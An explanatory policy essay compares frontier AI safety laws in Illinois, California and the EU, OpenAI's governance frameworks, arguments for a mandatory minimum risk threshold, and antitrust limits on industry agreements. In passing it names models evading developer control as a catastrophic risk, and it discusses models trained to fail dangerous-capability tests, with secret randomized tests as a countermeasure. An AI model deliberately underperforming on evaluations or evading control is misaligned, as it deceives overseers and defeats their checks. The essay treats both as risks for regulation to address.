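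The Illinois audit is mainly a compliance review. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement that it follow its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the thresholds are strict enough. The company must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact it. State officials who ask for a copy may also get a redacted one.

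### What the EU adds

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties, and developers can show that they meet them by following its voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, are not on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the Act if it covers their models, but they have to demonstrate this in another way.

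The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) restricts how companies can define thresholds. For the main risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. The company must allow a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that fail. It may continue to develop or sell a model only if it finds the risk acceptable, but it decides for itself what is acceptable.

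Setting the tiers in advance makes it harder for companies to adjust their risk tolerance as a launch approaches. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that it stops them from doing so, but a company can still change its framework if it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days.

The AI Office receives far more evidence than the public does. Companies that follow the code give it their unredacted frameworks and reports on each model. They may redact the reports only where national security law requires it. The reports include all relevant test results, an account of how the company elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. The Office could therefore compare several companies' thresholds, tests and safeguards, even though the code doesn't standardize them. It could ask a company why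 it accepted a risk that its competitors did not.

The code also contains a rule that resembles a marginal-risk clause. A company doesn't have to meet the code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This makes sense if the downloadable model is better at everything, because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker one. But a model can be worse overall and still be better at biology. The code refers to "capabilities" in general, so the AI Office would need to clarify whether a company must compare them one by one.

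Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes escalating powers, starting with requesting documents and then evaluating the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the Office can also require stronger safeguards and impose fines. The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", so outsiders may hear little about early disagreements.

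### Enforcing a promise or enforcing a minimum

Heron scored 71% on its developer's virology questions. The developer's framework requires a laboratory trial once a model reaches a warning score of 60%. Suppose the developer releases Heron without that trial, and a competitor whose warning score is 80% releases an equally capable model, also without a trial. California could fine Heron's developer for breaking its own framework, but the competitor would have followed its own. If the law required a trial at a shared warning score of 65%, both companies would have broken the law.

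Heron's developer could avoid a fine next time by raising its own warning score to 80%. The state laws require it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change. A law that enforces only a company's own commitments therefore gives the company a reason to weaken them.

Such a law can still be useful. AI Lab Watch reported that OpenAI had ignored a promise of outside audits before dropping it in 2025. California could now fine a company for ignoring a promise in its legally required framework, or for making any misleading public statement about its compliance.

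The state fines may be too small to deter violations, though. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum state fine, in about half an hour. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. If skipping a safeguard earned the company $20 million and regulators caught one violation in four, the fine would have to exceed $80 million to remove the incentive. The maximum state fine alone wouldn't deter the company, although a state could count several violations separately and a public lawsuit would also hurt the company's reputation.

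### What the statutory definition of catastrophic risk could do

All three states define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
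- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A regulator could work backwards from this definition to a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, but it would have to consider the total risk as well as each developer's share. Suppose it let each developer's models add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of such an incident. If twelve developers each reached that limit, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one incident would be about 1.2% per year.

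The laws specify how severe an incident must be, but not how likely, so one company could consider a 1 in 100 chance "material" and another could ignore anything below 1 in 10. The laws also don't link the definition to a test result, so even companies that agreed on a minimum probability could disagree about whether a particular model exceeded it.

The definition also leaves out much of the harm that developers worry about. Read literally, it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed a model throughout an attack that caused $2 billion in damage, the attack would fall outside the definition. Most of the harm that Anterola and colleagues estimate comes from human criminals who commit many small frauds, so it would fail both this condition and the single-incident rule. AI research automation isn't on the list and would count only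 if it led to one of the three kinds of incident.

The definition does settle the baseline for information, which companies set differently. A company may disregard the risk from information only if it is already public in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. It can't excuse its own model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This prevents the baseline from rising with every model release.

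California's Department of Technology must review parts of the state's AI law every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. But the review doesn't have to include the definition of catastrophic risk, which lacks a probability and a test, so legislators would have to address those gaps themselves.

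### How OpenAI fits its policy to these laws

OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes voluntary practices that go beyond what the law requires.

Whether a state can enforce a developer's promise could depend on which document contains it. California can fine a company for breaking the framework that the law requires it to publish. If OpenAI's required framework is the Frontier Governance Framework, the company could argue that the Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development of a Critical model is only a voluntary promise. A court might disagree, since OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its risk management. The same question could arise for Anthropic, which also has separate compliance documents.

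The law has also made OpenAI cover a risk it had stopped tracking. OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks in its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the EU code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers it. Persuasion and harmful manipulation may not match exactly as categories, but the shared list made it harder for a company to drop a risk.

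OpenAI may already need to update its legal framework. The top cyber tier in the May version repeats the Critical threshold, which Astra reached in September, and the EU code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. To keep following the code, OpenAI would need to add a higher cyber tier, though it may have done this in a version that only the AI Office has seen. A rule about the form of thresholds can thus force a company to plan ahead without specifying where the thresholds should be.

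### The case for a mandatory minimum

Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum so that strict companies don't come under pressure to match lax ones. They think auditors could already use shared thresholds to compare companies, and that a regulator could enforce them later. A voluntary minimum might be enough if developers are in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would need the threat of a penalty to keep to it.

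Others support parts of this case. Koessler and colleagues would have regulators decide how much risk is tolerable, and OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want shared limits. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of Illinois's SB 315, compared AI with cars and air travel, which governments made safer without banning them. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the thresholds companies report on are still not standardised.

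### Five objections and the best replies

**Measurement is immature.** Koessler and colleagues wouldn't let risk estimates alone determine thresholds, and Anterola and colleagues could not set a threshold for biology. But a minimum doesn't have to depend on a risk estimate. A law could require every large developer to run the same cyber test and apply basic safeguards if its model passes. The states already regulate companies according to training compute, which is a much cruder measure. This argument is convincing for cyberattacks. For biology, a law could currently do little more than require developers to run the same tests and report them in the same way.

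**Rules age quickly.** When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he stressed that laws for such a young technology must be adaptable. OpenAI's models later gave support to this concern by solving AISI's hardest simulated network much sooner than AISI had expected. Compute limits also age. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now.

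Legislators could require testing by law and let a regulator choose and replace the tests. The EU code instead requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". That wording won't go out of date, but two companies can disagree about what it means. A published list of tests with a fixed date for review would be easier to enforce.

**The minimum could become the norm.** A legal minimum could give stricter companies an excuse to relax. Williams and Freund fear that Anthropic's looser promises will do the same. Whether a minimum would do more harm than good depends on how many companies are below it when it takes effect. Suppose four companies each receive 1,000 dangerous requests, and the law requires filters that stop 90% of them. If all four settle at exactly 90%, 400 requests get through.

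| Share stopped before the law | Requests that get through before | Requests that get through after |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, 97%, 80% and 50% | 740 | 400 |
| 99%, 97%, 96% and 88% | 200 | 400 |

In the first case, the law helps even though the two best companies relax. In the second, it doubles the number of requests that get through. Legislators could reduce this danger by keeping the current duty alongside the minimum, so that a company with a stricter framework would have to follow it or publicly explain any change. They could also raise the minimum as safeguards improve.

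**Developers train towards the test.** Kaplan's worry that developers would work around a perplexity limit also applies to tests for dangerous abilities. A company would want a low score, so it might train its model to fail that particular test. Evaluators could keep several equivalent tests secret and choose one at random. If a company had learned the content of one test out of five, its training would help only one time in five. The EU code also provides for giving independent evaluators a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where available, its written reasoning. This access would make deliberate failure easier to spot. Secret tests are harder for outsiders to check, so more than one institution should hold them.

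**Some developers are outside the jurisdiction.** Anthropic has argued that less careful developers might take the lead if it slowed down alone, and a law that applied only to some companies could have the same result. Crowell & Moring reply in part that the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the company is based. These laws work best against companies that sell access and want to keep their customers, and less well against downloadable models, because a fine can't remove copies that people already have. The $500 million revenue limit also excludes some developers from the main duties, even if their models are just as capable.

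A minimum that does not cover every developer can still reduce risks inside the companies it does cover, such as a model evading control. Incomplete coverage is therefore a better argument for international agreement than for having no minimum.

Companies may also resist because of the cost. PYMNTS reports that the Illinois audit requirement met opposition during the debate, and mentions TechNet, a coalition of technology executives. A common test could lower some costs by replacing several others, but only if the states and the EU all accepted its results.

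### Who could set the minimum

| Rule-setter | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand documents, test models, require safeguards and impose fines | A shared threshold to enforce, and authority over models outside the EU market |
| US states | Impose duties on any large developer with users in the state, and sue those that break them | Power to stop a federal law from overriding theirs |
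| Standards bodies | Write detailed, public test methods | Power to make companies use them |
| Frontier Model Forum | Agree on definitions and tests with help from the companies' own specialists | Independence from its members and authority over other companies |
| International agreement | Include the governments of competing developers | Usually, any direct power over companies |

The AI Office has the strongest powers and the best evidence. It also chairs a taskforce where the code's signatories discuss how to apply the code consistently. The taskforce could agree on common tests without a new law. However, the code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, so the Office would struggle to fine a company merely for choosing a higher threshold than its rivals. It would have to show that the company had failed to assess or reduce the risk adequately.

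Standards bodies could make the existing laws more demanding. All three state laws require companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If a recognised body published a standard for cyber thresholds, a company could still ignore it but would have to defend that choice in public. Such bodies often take years to agree, though. The Frontier Model Forum could work faster and has already published common definitions, but its members would be writing their own rules.

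Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so the compact could involve the governments of nearly all the leading developers.

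The announced subjects don't include a common capability threshold, and G20 agreements aren't normally legally binding. In Seoul in 2024, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, but companies still don't have a common one. The compact would be more likely to change what companies do if governments agreed to accept each other's test results and then wrote the same minimum into their own laws. Britain would also have to legislate, and Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill.

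### What competition law allows companies to agree on

Companies that agree on a common minimum without government involvement risk breaking competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. An agreement to delay releases or limit capability would be the riskiest, because it directly restricts what customers can buy. Sharing test methods is safer, as long as each company makes its own decisions about products and prices.

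A safety motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public, much as people now argue that competition weakens AI safeguards. The court rejected this defence and held that it was for Congress to decide whether competition was harmful in a particular industry.

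The EU has sometimes been more flexible. In 1999, the European Commission allowed washing machine manufacturers to agree to stop selling their least energy-efficient models, because the benefits to consumers and the environment outweighed the loss of choice. AI developers could make a similar argument for agreeing on minimum safeguards, but they would have to show that the agreement was necessary and didn't eliminate competition.

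Developers can reduce the legal risk of an agreement by asking the authorities to review it first. The US Department of Justice, for example, can state whether it currently intends to challenge a planned agreement. A law that set the minimum would remove most of that risk, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement with their competitors.
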